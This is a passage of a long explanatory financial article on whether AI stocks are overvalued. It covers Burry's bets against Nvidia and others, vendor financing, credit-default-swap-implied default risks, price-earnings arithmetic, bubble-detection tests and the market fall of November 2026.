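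The risk for Nvidia's shareholders is that the company receives revenue now but may have to pay out years later. Shareholders may also take a sale as evidence of demand when it depended partly on Nvidia's own promise. According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Burry wrote in July 2026 that much of Nvidia's current and future demand came from circular financing of this kind and not from end customers.

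Chicago Booth considers vendor financing one of the least transparent parts of the market and says nobody can measure it reliably. Nvidia's sales figures do allow a rough upper limit on the sales it supports directly. Most hyperscalers can borrow without Nvidia's help, and its other data-centre customers accounted for 44% of its data-centre sales in the latest quarter. Nvidia certainly didn't support all of those sales. The indirect effect could be larger. When Nvidia invests in an AI company that rents from a hyperscaler, some of the money can return to Nvidia through the hyperscaler's chip orders.

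### Is Nvidia like Enron?

Nvidia's deals became much larger in the summer of 2026. On July 27 its shares fell nearly 5% after a report that it was discussing guarantees on about $250 billion of financing for OpenAI, according to the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost. Burry said this amounted to Nvidia guaranteeing purchases of its own chips.

Two weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would work with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Burry called the plan a sign of desperation (Stenlund, 2026, *Blankarlegendaren sågar Nvidia*) and a "Wall Street stunt" with "shades of Enron" (Robertson, 2026, *Michael Burry doubles down on Nvidia short after $500B chip deal*). On August 13, he wrote on X that the problem was much bigger than one company and far more dangerous to investors and the economy than Enron had been.

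Enron was an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. It had moved debts and bad investments into partnerships that looked independent but relied on Enron's own shares and guarantees. This made its profits look higher and its debt look lower to investors than they really were. Several Enron executives went to prison.

Nvidia had already rejected the comparison in its November 2025 memo to analysts. It said that, unlike Enron, it did not use separate companies to hide debt and inflate revenue, and that it did not rely on vendor financing to grow. According to the Chinese financial outlet Gelonghui, Jensen Huang, then chief executive, answered the charge of circular financing in August 2026 by saying that demand from AI labs, startups, cloud companies and governments was real.

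An investment differs from hidden debt mainly in whether outsiders can see what the company might have to pay. If Nvidia buys $1 billion of a customer's shares, the purchase appears in its accounts and Nvidia can lose at most $1 billion. If Nvidia guarantees $1 billion of a customer's debt, the full amount usually doesn't appear among its own debts, but it must disclose the guarantee and record a liability for what it expects to pay. Shareholders can then judge the risk by reading the notes to the accounts. Enron's shareholders couldn't, because its accounts misled them about who would bear the losses.

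On the public evidence, the Enron comparison is unfair to Nvidia, because Nvidia or its partners announced the deals that journalists, analysts and Burry himself have been arguing over. But disclosure doesn't make the deals safe, and Nvidia's 2025 claim that it did not rely on vendor financing is harder to defend after the plans of summer 2026.

The terms Burry described would leave Nvidia with a good deal of risk. He wrote that Nvidia would take about 25% of the equity in the new arrangements and guarantee the chips' resale value, according to the Chinese finance site JRJ. Suppose a fund buys $10 billion of chips and Nvidia guarantees that they will be worth $3 billion after four years. If they sell for only $1 billion, Nvidia owes the fund $2 billion. Old chips are most likely to sell for that little when demand for computing is weak, so Nvidia would have to pay while its own sales were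 falling. The guarantee also exposes Nvidia directly to losses if its chips lose value as quickly as Burry expects.

Still, the $500 billion is a target. The partners signed memorandums of understanding, which are usually not binding, and hope to raise the money over a long period. Burry's two criticisms are also hard to reconcile, because a plan that is mostly a publicity stunt can't be creating much artificial demand.

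### The essay "Mark to Swap"

On November 20, 2026, a former bank analyst who writes as "Groundbreaker" published an essay, "Mark to Swap: How the Market is Mispricing the AI Boom". Burry told his followers that he had not written it but that they must read it. Groundbreaker argues that the credit default swap market gives a better picture of AI companies' debts than the credit rating agencies do. *Michael Burry Is Almost All Long* (Ehsan, 2026) sets out the main figures.

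In mid-November, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt for five years cost $316,000 a year, or 3.16%, up from 0.76% a year earlier. Insuring the same amount of CoreWeave's debt cost $1,145,000 a year, or 11.45%.

Groundbreaker turned these prices into default risks. A default rarely wipes out a lender completely, and analysts usually assume that lenders recover 40% of what they are owed. The seller of the swap therefore expects to pay out 60% of the insured amount after a default. To break even on average, the seller has to charge 60% of the yearly default rate:

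yearly default rate = swap price ÷ share of the debt lost in a default

For Oracle, the yearly default rate works out to 3.16% divided by 0.6, or about 5.3%. The standard formula for the chance of default within five years, 1 − e^(−5 × yearly rate), treats default as a continuous risk. For Oracle, this gives about 23%, which is lower than the 26% from adding the five yearly risks because a company that has already defaulted can't do so again.

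| Company and date | Swap price per year | Implied yearly default rate | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, November 2025 | 0.76% | 1.3% | 6% |
| Nvidia, August 2026 | 0.80% | 1.3% | 6% |
| Oracle, November 2026 | 3.16% | 5.3% | 23% |
| CoreWeave, November 2026 | 11.45% | 19.1% | 61% |

The table uses the August price that Gelonghui reported for Nvidia. That price had more than doubled since late May, but traders still considered Nvidia about as safe in August as they had considered Oracle in 2025.

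This estimate assumes a 40% recovery rate. The same swap price would imply a 51% chance of default if CoreWeave's lenders recovered only 20%, and an 85% chance if they recovered 70%. Some of Groundbreaker's critics argue that lenders would recover a lot because data centres with a power supply are scarce. They may be right, but at a given swap price, a higher recovery rate means that traders think default is more likely.

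### Why swap prices overstate the chance of default

The formula assumes that the seller of a swap charges just enough to cover the average loss. In practice, sellers charge more because companies tend to default in bad times, when the seller is probably losing money elsewhere too. If half of Oracle's swap price is this extra charge, the real chance of default within five years is about 12%.

Demand from banks can push the price up further. A bank that has lent a lot to AI companies may want protection against losses across the industry, but it can't buy swaps on most private data centres, so it buys them on Oracle or CoreWeave. Xiao Xiaopao (2026), in *Mark to Swap*, a Chinese commentary on the essay of the same name, lists this among the main replies to Groundbreaker. Banks started buying the swaps heavily only about 13 months ago, so there is little history to show what a normal price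 would be.

Xiao responds that the price is real even if hedging has raised it, because banks are willing to pay it to get rid of the risk. This is a fair point about borrowing costs, since a new lender will look at the swap price before setting an interest rate, whether or not Oracle is likely to default. But it does not justify treating the 23% and 61% as estimates of what will happen.

Burry's paper losses in 2006 are another reason to be careful with swap prices. Mortgage swaps became cheaper that year even as defaults rose. The market badly underestimated the risk then, and it can also overestimate it.

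### The gap between swaps and credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade borrowers on a scale of about 20 notches. The upper half is investment grade, and the rest is junk. Groundbreaker found that the rating normally associated with each AI company's swap price was four to seven notches below its actual rating, or 5.3 on average. Oracle is still rated investment grade, but its swaps trade like those of a junk-rated company.

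Some gap between swap prices and credit ratings is normal, because agencies try to look past short-term changes and adjust their ratings slowly. But a general fear of default can't explain the rise in the AI companies' swaps, since, according to Xiao, an index of swaps on investment-grade companies in North America has barely moved over the past year. Either traders know something about these companies that the agencies have been slow to accept, or the banks' hedging has distorted the prices. The gap alone isn't enough to tell which.

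Groundbreaker's precedent is the subprime crisis. In January 2006, banks introduced the ABX, an index that gave investors a public price for subprime mortgage risk. The index fell sharply in February 2007, five months before the rating agencies made their large downgrades. It correctly signaled risk that the agencies had misjudged, but one case isn't enough to tell how often a jump in swap prices is a false alarm.

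Oracle's credit rating is only one notch above junk. If it were downgraded, the many funds that are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds would have to sell Oracle's. Those sales would push down the bonds' prices and make it more expensive for Oracle to borrow again.

### What happens to the value of the data centres

The essay's title refers to using swap prices to revalue data centres. A long lease is much like a bond, because the tenant promises to pay a fixed amount each year. If the tenant becomes less likely to pay, the lease loses value, and so does the building.

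Suppose a tenant owes $100 million a year for 15 years. An investor who wants a 6% return would pay about $971 million for that income. Oracle's swap price rose by 2.4 percentage points in a year. If the investor adds that increase to the return they want, bringing it to 8.4%, the same income is worth about $835 million, or 14% less. An owner who had borrowed $874 million against the building, 90% of its original value, would now owe more than the building was worth.

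Groundbreaker made this kind of calculation for 25 data-centre campuses worth about $207 billion. Higher swap prices alone had reduced their value by an estimated 16%, and higher government bond yields brought the fall to 24%. On average, the owners had lost about 40% of their own money. The loss was 72% where Oracle was the tenant and 91% where CoreWeave was. According to Xiao, developers had typically borrowed 85% to 95% of the cost, and more than half of the 25 campuses were now worth less than the debt on them.

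These are losses on paper. A bank usually can't demand repayment just because the tenant's swap price has risen, and an owner whose tenant keeps paying still has the rent to cover the loan. That owner has much less reason to default than the American homeowners in Xiao's comparison, who stopped paying their mortgages in 2008 because they owed more than their houses were worth.

Owners would run into trouble when they had to refinance, and developers when they wanted to start a new campus, because lenders would then use the lower value. EconoTimes' *Michael Burry Stock Tracker Puts Oracle’s Five-Year Default Risk at 23%* (2026) and Xiao reported that in November HSBC was selling some data-centre loans for about 85% of their value. This is stronger evidence than a calculation because the bank was prepared to take a loss, though banks might sell their worst loans first.

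Groundbreaker accepts that the essay could be early or wrong. According to Xiao, the essay's argument would fail if swap prices fell and the trillion-dollar valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic held up. Even if the argument is right, it gives little help with timing. In the spring of 2007, swap prices suggested that Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers deserved junk ratings, but by Xiao's count Bear Stearns survived for about eight more months and Lehman for 14.

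### Which companies can pay for themselves?

The biggest spenders are much stronger financially than the average borrower in Groundbreaker's essay. As a group, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft could have paid for the past year's building from their own cash flow, but in the latest quarter only Microsoft could still do so.

| Borrower | Where the money mainly comes from | Signs of strain |
|---|---|---|
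| Microsoft | its own cash flow | few; in late 2025 it was the only hyperscaler that had not recently sold bonds |
| Amazon, Google and Meta | their own cash flow, with more borrowing in 2026 | negative free cash flow in the latest quarter |
| Oracle | its software business, bonds, and landlords who borrow | one notch above junk; swap price four times as high as a year earlier |
| CoreWeave | loans, many of them secured on chips | swap price of 11.45% |
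| Anthropic | customers, investors, and companies that borrow to buy chips for it | $895 billion of commitments; a small operating loss in the third quarter |

Oracle is stronger than the comparison with 2008 suggests. It earns steady income from business software, whereas Bear Stearns depended on loans it had to renew every night.

Specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave have less to fall back on. Chicago Booth reported that they had borrowed about $35 billion directly against chips and other assets. Many sign long leases but rent their computers to AI companies under shorter contracts. If an AI company leaves or demands a lower price, the cloud company still has to pay its landlord. Xiao expects these companies to be the first to fail in a downturn, much as the subprime lender New Century went bankrupt well before the big banks.

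Some of their lenders are better protected than the swap prices suggest. In March 2026 CoreWeave took out an $8.5 billion loan secured on its chips, and Moody's rated the loan A3, which is investment grade, according to the newsletter Asymmetric Intelligence & Innovation. If CoreWeave failed, those lenders could take the chips, while its ordinary lenders would have to share what was left. But the protection depends on the chips' resale value, which would probably be low if other cloud companies were failing at the same time.

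AI companies have started to use similar loans. In June 2026 Apollo and Blackstone set up a company to raise $35 billion of debt for Anthropic's computing, Chicago Booth reports. The company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, so its lenders depend on Anthropic's rent and on the value of the chips.

Nvidia's exposure to weaker borrowers is large but not overwhelming. If a credit squeeze cut its data-centre sales to non-hyperscalers by a third, and nobody else bought the chips, Nvidia's total revenue would fall by about 14%. The fall would be larger if the squeeze also reached OpenAI and Anthropic, because the hyperscalers are building much of their new capacity for those two companies.

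## Are AI share prices too high for the profits behind them?

Burry could be right about AI shares even if every company that borrowed for the AI build-out repays its lenders, because shareholders can lose money by paying too much for a company's profits.

A share is worth the profits its owner can expect from it, with distant profits counting for less than near ones. But nobody can observe a company's future profits, so two people can agree on every published number and still disagree about whether the price is too high. Economists therefore have to rely on indirect evidence to recognise a bubble. They compare prices with current profits, look for price patterns that resemble past bubbles, or ask investors what they think.

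### How much growth does a price-earnings ratio imply?

The price-earnings ratio is a company's share price divided by its yearly profit per share. If a share costs $200 and the company earns $5 a share, the ratio is 40. At that rate, the company would take 40 years to earn the price of the share, so the buyer must be expecting profits to grow.

Suppose the buyer wants a return of 10% a year for ten years and the company pays no dividends. The $200 share then has to reach $519. Suppose also that by then the company has matured and its ratio has dropped to 15, a fairly ordinary level. At that ratio, a $519 share needs a profit of about $34.60, so profit per share has to grow almost sevenfold, or 21% a year. For any starting ratio, the sum is:

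yearly profit growth = 1.10 × (starting ratio ÷ 15)^(1/10) − 1

A starting ratio of 25 requires growth of about 16% a year, and a ratio of 100 requires 33%. The required growth also depends a good deal on the final ratio. If investors still paid 25 times profit after ten years, the company that started at 40 times profit would need growth of only 15% a year.

### The ratios of Burry's targets

The next table applies the formula to Cisco at its peak and to four of Burry's targets at share prices from the weeks before the US market's record high on October 6, 2026. The ratios are approximate, and the profits are from financial years that ended well before the dates of those prices.

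| Company and date of price | Market value | Yearly profit | Ratio | Growth needed for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, March 2000 | $560 billion | $2.7 billion (to July 2000) | 210 | 43% a year |
| Palantir, August 25, 2026 | $420 billion | $1.6 billion (2025) | 260 | 46% a year |
| Micron, September 29, 2026 | $1.2 trillion | $8.5 billion (to August 2025) | 140 | 38% a year |
| Nvidia, August 25, 2026 | $5.05 trillion | $120 billion (to January 2026) | 42 | 22% a year |
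| Oracle, August 25, 2026 | $405 billion | $12.4 billion (to May 2025) | 33 | 19% a year |

To justify the price investors paid for its shares in 2000, Cisco needed to earn about $97 billion in 2010. It earned $7.8 billion, nearly three times its 2000 profit. The internet had become as important as its supporters had hoped, but Cisco's shares were still more than two thirds below their peak.

Palantir is the only one of the four that looks clearly as expensive as Cisco did. Its profits are growing fast, so its ratio on 2026 profits will be lower. But even if profit tripled in 2026, the ratio would be about 86, and Palantir would then need to grow about 31% a year for another decade.

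Using newer profits changes the result for Nvidia considerably. Its gross profit in the quarter that ended in October was about $87 billion. If operating costs and tax took 25% of that, as they did a year earlier, it earned about $65 billion, or $260 billion at a yearly rate. The ratio at August's share price then drops from 42 to 19, and the growth needed drops to about 13% a year. Even at that rate, Nvidia would have to earn almost $875 billion a year by 2036, more than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together are spending on all their capital projects in 2026.

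Micron's profits have also soared, so its current ratio is far below 140. For a ratio of 15, it would need to earn $80 billion a year, more than twice its revenue in the 2025 financial year. A severe memory shortage may make that possible, but it is unclear whether such profits would last.

The November fall made the market as a whole only slightly cheaper. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The stock market is still $5 trillion below its AI-fueled peak*, reported that the S&P 500 companies were worth roughly $70 trillion on October 6. After the rebound of November 23, they were worth about $5 trillion (7%) less.

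### The case that the prices were justified

Investors who refuse to pay high ratios would have missed Nvidia. Its shares cost roughly $18 in January 2023, about 100 times its profit per share for the year just ending. By the formula, profit had to grow 17-fold in ten years to justify that price, and it grew 27-fold in three. A ratio of 100 looked as reckless then as Palantir's 260 does now, perhaps more so, because Nvidia's profits had just fallen by more than half.

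The profits have continued. Nvidia's latest quarter beat forecasts and was its first with more than $100 billion in revenue. AI companies' revenue has also exceeded most forecasters' expectations, according to Todd's review. If analysts' forecasts have been too low for several years, a share price that looks too high based on those forecasts may be about right.

High prices can also be rational when nobody knows how well a technology will do. Five economists at the European Central Bank explain why in a blog post (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026, *The AI boom*). A shareholder can lose no more than the purchase price, but the possible gain has no obvious limit. If a company's profits are certain to grow by 15% a year, they will quadruple in ten years. If growth is instead equally likely to be 5% or 25% a year, profits will either rise by about 60% or grow more than ninefold,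 which averages to 5.5 times the starting level. The average growth rate is the same in both cases, but the uncertain company is worth about a third more if investors don't mind the risk.

This argument fits a young company better than a very large one. Nvidia is already worth $5 trillion and can't easily grow ninefold, so the chance of spectacular growth can account for less of its price.

### The case that the ratios look too low

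A ratio of 19 is reassuring only if the profits last. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that in this boom "the bubble actually may be in the earnings themselves." Nvidia's profits come largely from its customers' capital expenditure. If that spending is a mistake, the profits are temporary and the ratio understates how expensive the shares are.

Suppose Nvidia's revenue fell by a third and its gross margin dropped from 75% to 60% because chips were no longer scarce. Its gross profit would fall by nearly half, and its net profit by at least as much, since it couldn't cut its wage bill that quickly. The share price would fall too, because if it didn't, the price-to-earnings ratio would rise from 19 to 36 or more.

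Some of the customers' money also comes from the companies that supply them. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes a review by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) of 14 circular deals since 2023. In these deals, AI companies received about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, and promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return. If one of these AI companies got into trouble, its suppliers' revenue forecasts and the value of their investments in it would both fall.

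Micron shows how a low ratio of share price to profit can mislead. In mid-2018, near the top of an earlier memory boom, its shares cost less than six times its yearly profit. By the end of the year they had lost about half their value. Investors in cyclical businesses often pay a low ratio at the peak, because they know the profits won't last, and a high one at the bottom. A fairer test uses the average profit over a whole cycle. If Micron earned $100 billion in a boom year but averaged $40 billion, a market value of $1.2 trillion would be 12 times its boom-year profit and 30 times its average profit.

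Economists have a version of this test for the whole market, the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), which compares share prices with average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years. Andersson and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the US CAPE was close to its historical peak, at levels last seen in the dot-com boom. But the ten-year average includes years when Nvidia earned less than $5 billion. If the rise in AI profits is permanent, those years are a poor guide to what the companies are worth, and CAPE makes the market look more expensive than it is. The ordinary price-earnings ratio has the opposite flaw, because it makes shares look too cheap if the rise is temporary.

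### How concentrated the market is

The ten biggest US companies make up 40% of the S&P 500, and eight of the ten are technology companies, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. If the share prices of those ten fell by 30% and the others didn't move, the index and the funds that track it would lose 12%.

When a few companies make up much of an index, it can rise even as most of its shares fall. One day in late October 2025, the S&P 500 reached a record while nearly 80% of its stocks fell, according to The Free Press. The same month, the IMF warned that concentration risk was greater than in the dot-com period (The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns*, 2025). Households in the euro area hold about €440 billion of US technology shares, mostly through funds, and Andersson and colleagues think many do not realise how much their investments depend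 on a few companies.

The index's concentration in a few companies is not evidence that their prices are too high. If those companies earn an unusually large share of the profits, they should make up an unusually large share of the index. Concentration does affect how many people would lose money if Burry is right.

### Burry's claim about Nvidia's stock-based pay

Burry also argued that Nvidia's published profits overstate what belongs to its shareholders, because the company pays employees partly in shares. Each new share leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company. Companies can reverse this by buying back their own shares and canceling them.

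In November 2025 Burry wrote on X that Nvidia had earned about $205 billion since the start of 2018 and spent $112.5 billion of it on buybacks, yet still ended up with 47 million more shares. In his view, the entire $112.5 billion went to offsetting the shares given to employees. Counting it as a cost would roughly halve the owners' earnings and double the price-earnings ratio.

In a memo to analysts, Nvidia corrected the number to $91 billion in buybacks and wrote that Burry had apparently added the taxes it paid when employees received their shares. Nvidia also wrote that its pay was similar to that of its peers, and that employees' gains from a rising share price did not mean the original grants had been too generous.

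Nvidia is right that those taxes are not buybacks. But they do belong in an estimate of what stock-based pay costs, because when an employee's shares vest, Nvidia withholds some of them and pays the tax in cash instead of issuing more shares. Even leaving the taxes out only lowers the estimate from 55% of profits to 44%.

The bigger problem is that Burry values the shares granted to employees at the price Nvidia later paid to buy shares back. Suppose Nvidia grants an employee a share worth $10 and later buys one back for $100 to offset it. The accounts already deduct a $10 cost from profit, but Burry counts $100. Shareholders did give up something that turned out to be worth $100. But $90 of that came from a rise in the share price that is unlikely to repeat on the same scale, so his figure is a poor guide to future costs.

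In the year to January 2026, Nvidia charged around $6 billion for stock-based pay. If the true cost were four times as high, its profit would have been $102 billion instead of $120 billion, and August's price-to-earnings ratio would have been about 50 instead of 42, a notable increase but far less than a doubling.

### Statistical tests for a bubble

Some economists look for bubbles in the path of prices alone. They reason that someone who pays $50 for a share worth $40 is paying the extra $10, the bubble, only in the hope of selling to somebody else. Dividends will never repay that $10, so it has to grow as fast as the return the buyer could get elsewhere, say 10% a year. If profits grow more slowly than that, the bubble makes up more and more of the price, and the price rises at an increasing rate.

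The simplest version of the test estimates the number δ in this equation:

price today = δ × price yesterday + a random change

Share prices normally wander without a pattern, and δ is then very close to 1. If δ is reliably above 1, rises build on one another, which statisticians call explosive behaviour. Repeating the estimate over many different periods shows when each explosive episode started and ended.

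Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025) applied a test of this kind to the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla). They found bubbles between December 2022 and January 2025 in the Nasdaq and in all of the seven except Apple. In *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), they still saw clear signs of exuberance in most of the seven, especially Nvidia.

Two other groups think such tests find bubbles too easily. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) point out that older tests assume price swings stay about the same size, but AI shares go through calm and volatile periods, so a burst of large swings can look like a bubble. They allowed for changes in the size of swings and counted a bubble only if the signal lasted at least two months. The older method flagged 11 of 12 large technology companies in 2022–2026, while theirs flagged six. They dated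 a bubble in the chip manufacturer TSMC from September 2025 and in Alphabet and Micron from October 2025. All three bubbles were continuing when the data ended in early 2026. They found only brief episodes in Palantir and none in the Nasdaq index.

Their result for Nvidia is odd. They date its bubble from November 2023 to September 2024, but by their own figures the shares reached $147 in November 2024, and they stood at $208 in August 2026, so people who bought during the supposed bubble did very well. Micron was worth about $450 billion in March 2026, when the test already indicated a bubble, and its value had more than doubled by late September. Anyone who had sold it short because of the test would have lost more than they received for the shares.

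Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* that a sensible price can look explosive when an important technology spreads, because expected profits can themselves accelerate for a while. They simulated markets with a technology boom but no bubble. The standard test still detected a bubble in 93% of the simulations when they used share prices, and in all of them when they used the ratio of prices to dividends. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) also warns that explosive prices can reflect explosive fundamentals.

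Chen and colleagues then estimated how much of the real price movements they could explain by productivity, patents and investment in information technology, and tested the remainder for bubbles. They still found a bubble in the dot-com boom, from December 1999 to March 2000. For the AI rally of 2020–2025, they found none in the index, although there were signals of bubbles in Tesla and Apple.

This is the best statistical evidence against Burry, but it doesn't address his main argument, which is that the investment itself is excessive. A method that treats heavy investment as a sound reason for high prices can't detect that kind of bubble. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a boom can raise their technology measures and hide part of the excess. Their data also end before most of Micron's rise, and even in the dot-com case, the adjusted test gave only about three months' warning.

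### Can AI succeed and its shareholders still lose?

Much of the public argument fails to separate whether AI works from whether the people who own AI shares today will make money. For example, the economist Servaas Storm argues in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (2025) that trying to improve models by adding more data, chips and money must fail, and that the data-centre bubble will therefore pop. His first claim has held up poorly, because AI systems have kept improving quickly.

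AI shares could be overpriced even if AI proves very useful, because competition can pass the gains from a technology to its users. If AI companies keep cutting prices to win customers from one another, businesses may get enormous value from AI while the companies selling it earn ordinary returns. The profits may also go to companies other than the ones investors have picked, or arrive too late for investors to earn back what they paid.

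Andersson and colleagues add a less obvious reason. While a technology is small, investors can spread the risk of its failure across many other holdings. Once the whole economy depends on it, they can't, so they want a higher return for owning shares. A share that pays $4 a year, growing 4% a year forever, is worth $100 to investors who want an 8% return and $80 to those who want 9%. The price falls by a fifth even though the company is doing as well as before. Andersson and colleagues conclude that a correction is likely whether or not today's prices are rational. They also say that nobody can know its timing in advance and that prices could still be much higher than today's after it, which makes their conclusion of limited use to anyone buying puts.

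The two questions are still connected, because the faster AI improves, the more its suppliers can grow and the higher the price-to-earnings ratio they can justify. Progress in AI therefore makes Burry's case harder to argue, especially against Nvidia, but he could still be right that the shares are overpriced.

### What central banks and fund managers think

In October 2025 the IMF estimated that shares worldwide were about 10% overvalued (IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript*, 2025). A fall large enough to erase that would be an ordinary correction, far smaller than the collapse Burry expects, though a worldwide average could hide much greater overvaluation in a few companies. Around the same time, the European Central Bank's vice-president, Luis de Guindos, called valuations "very high according to historical standards" and warned of an accident. He added that companies were healthier than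 in the dot-com bubble, according to *ECB warns on stretched AI valuations and sovereign debt risks*.

A year later, after prices had risen further, Vamvakidis and Wu listed an AI-driven correction as one of three main risks to financial markets, while noting the "exceptional earnings growth" of the companies behind the boom. The Bank of England's warning in November was mostly about borrowing. These institutions have a duty to point out what could go wrong, so their warnings are much weaker claims than forecasts. None of them gave a date for a correction, and investors who sold in October 2025 missed a year of gains.

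In Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers, 34% named an AI bubble as the biggest risk in November 2026, up from 23% in October, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) explains that the question was about which unlikely but damaging event worried them most, so the result does not mean that a third of them believe there is a bubble.

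*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to spend more. Managers with more technology shares than their benchmark outnumbered those with fewer by 37 percentage points in October and by 12 points in November.

Even then, more managers were betting on technology than against it. Cash made up only 3.6% of their assets, and just 3% predicted a recession. Share prices had been falling for weeks when they answered, so some of the new pessimism was probably a reaction to the fall.

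### Where the short sellers are

Short interest, the share of a company's stock that investors have sold short, shows how heavily they have bet on its price falling. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz compiled short interest figures for AI companies in a June 2026 post, which he updated in August (Tunguz, 2026, *The AI Skepticism Map*).

| Companies | Short interest |
|---|---|
| AI cloud companies (median) | 16.8% |
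| Developer tools and infrastructure software (median) | 9.5% |
| Business software and AI applications (median) | 8.9% |
| Nvidia | 1.2% |
| Hyperscalers (median) | 1.1% |

Some small AI companies had far higher levels, including 36.3% at the voice-software company SoundHound AI. Short interest in chip companies had fallen.

Most short sellers were therefore betting against companies that depend on borrowed money or on customers they have yet to win. Many shared Burry's bet against Nebius, but far fewer shared his bets against Nvidia and Micron. His remark that Nvidia was the least doubted of the AI companies was still true in the summer of 2026.

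The percentages exaggerate the contrast, though. Nvidia is so large that 1.2% of its shares were worth about $60 billion, more than the whole market value of many of the heavily shorted companies. Also, some short sales of AI cloud companies are hedges by investors who own those companies' convertible bonds (bonds the holder can exchange for shares), so these sales don't show what those investors think of AI.

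Tunguz names one other prominent investor with large bets against AI shares, Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, became known in 2024 for arguing that AI could match human researchers by 2027, so he is very unlikely to be betting that the technology will fail. Short interest also excludes put options, so Burry's own bets disappeared from these figures when he replaced his short sales with puts on September 28.

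## What happened to AI stocks and to Burry's bets in November 2026?

On October 6, eight days after Burry replaced his short sales with puts, the S&P 500 reached a record. Share prices then fell for most of the next seven weeks, led by AI companies. By November 20, the companies in the index had lost more than 11% of their value, or about $8 trillion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

| Date | Event | Share prices at the close |
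|---|---|---|
| October 6 | – | S&P 500 at a record |
| October 30 | Intel's forecast | AI shares fell |
| November 3 | Democrats won the US midterm elections; votes against data centres | – |
| November 5 | – | Philadelphia Semiconductor Index of chip companies down 12.25% |
| November 12 | Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia | Nvidia at about $166 |
| November 13 | – | QQQ, the Nasdaq-100 fund, 10.5% below its October 6 close |
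| November 20 | End of the week in which Anthropic listed its shares | Nvidia down nearly 14% on the day and 23% over the week |
| November 23 | Huang returned | S&P 500 up about 5%, Nvidia up 31.5% |
| November 25 | US inflation figure of 3.8% for October | Nasdaq-100 down 0.6%, Nvidia down 3.9% |
| November 30 | – | Nasdaq-100 at about 26,970 (possibly before the close), some 13% below its October 6 close |

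Prices swung so much within each day that many widely quoted figures were out of date by evening. On the morning of November 25, for example, ABC News' *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%* (2026) reported that Micron was down 9%, but the stock closed down 4.6%.

### Huang's resignation and return

Nvidia's shares were already falling when Huang resigned on November 12. The next morning they stood at $169.80, 26% lower than a month before (Moadel, 2026, *NVIDIA Rises 2% Despite Michael Burry Adding to Chip Shorts*). The company also faced scrutiny in Washington over Huang's testimony to the House of Representatives and over chip exports to China, which the Senate was reviewing. Investors at first treated the resignation as a problem only for Nvidia and bought shares in its rivals AMD and Broadcom, which might win customers from a weakened Nvidia.

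The next week they sold all three. Nvidia reported better results than analysts had forecast, but its shares still fell, to about $130 by November 20. Micron fell nearly 24% over the week, and AMD and Broadcom each fell more than 10%.

On Monday, November 23, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. President Donald Trump told CNBC that he had "convinced" the board to do it. Nvidia's shares had their biggest one-day gain in more than two decades, according to *Wall Street's sugar high quickly disappears* (Associated Press, 2026), and the S&P 500 companies regained about $3 trillion.

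The relief lasted one day. Huang's return raised new questions about who controlled Nvidia, since Trump also owned millions of dollars' worth of its shares. The credit rating agency S&P Global warned it might cut Nvidia's AA rating because of doubts about the board's independence and the company's reliance on one man. *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades* (Bomey, 2026) reported that by the close on November 25 Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion of market value since its October peak.

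That morning the Nasdaq-100 fell to 20% below its October high, the usual threshold for a bear market. Some headlines reported only that drop, but the index recovered later in the day. After falling as much as 4.7%, it closed down 0.6%, about 17% below the high. Investors usually use closing prices to define a bear market, so the index had not entered one.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic went public in the week of November 16, selling shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering in history. The price rose to $115, then fell below $83 for the first time on November 24, according to the Associated Press's *AI rout continues as market exuberance fades* (2026). In early trading the next day, it was about $79, 31% below its peak.

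The listing gave Anthropic, one of the two companies whose growth the hyperscalers are building for, a public share price. The fall of about 5% from the offer price was small, especially in a week when nearly all AI shares fell, and Anthropic had still raised its money. But anyone who bought near $115 lost almost a third within days.

### What Burry did

Burry began taking profits on November 5, the day chip shares fell by 12%. He sold a quarter of his puts on the VanEck Semiconductor ETF (SMH), a fund of chip companies. He also cut his bet against Caterpillar by 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Michael Burry Says He Cut Caterpillar Bearish Exposure by 75%* (2026). In September, his chip-fund puts had been on a similar fund, SOXX.

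A week later Burry reversed course. The Nasdaq-100 had bounced after falling to around 27,000, and on November 12 he told subscribers, "Behold the bull-trap." A bull trap is a brief rise that tempts investors to buy before prices fall again. He used the bounce to double his puts on the index and bought back some of the chip-fund puts he had sold. Tiarsmith (2026) reported in *Behold the Bull-Trap* that Burry compared October 6 with the dot-com peak of March 2000. According to the Chinese financial outlet Gelonghui, Burry expected technology shares to fall markedly by mid-2027.

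After Huang resigned, Burry advised Nvidia's shareholders to "get out." He thought Nvidia's growth might slow and its margins might fall, and that the damage could spread to CoreWeave, Nebius and the chip manufacturer TSMC.

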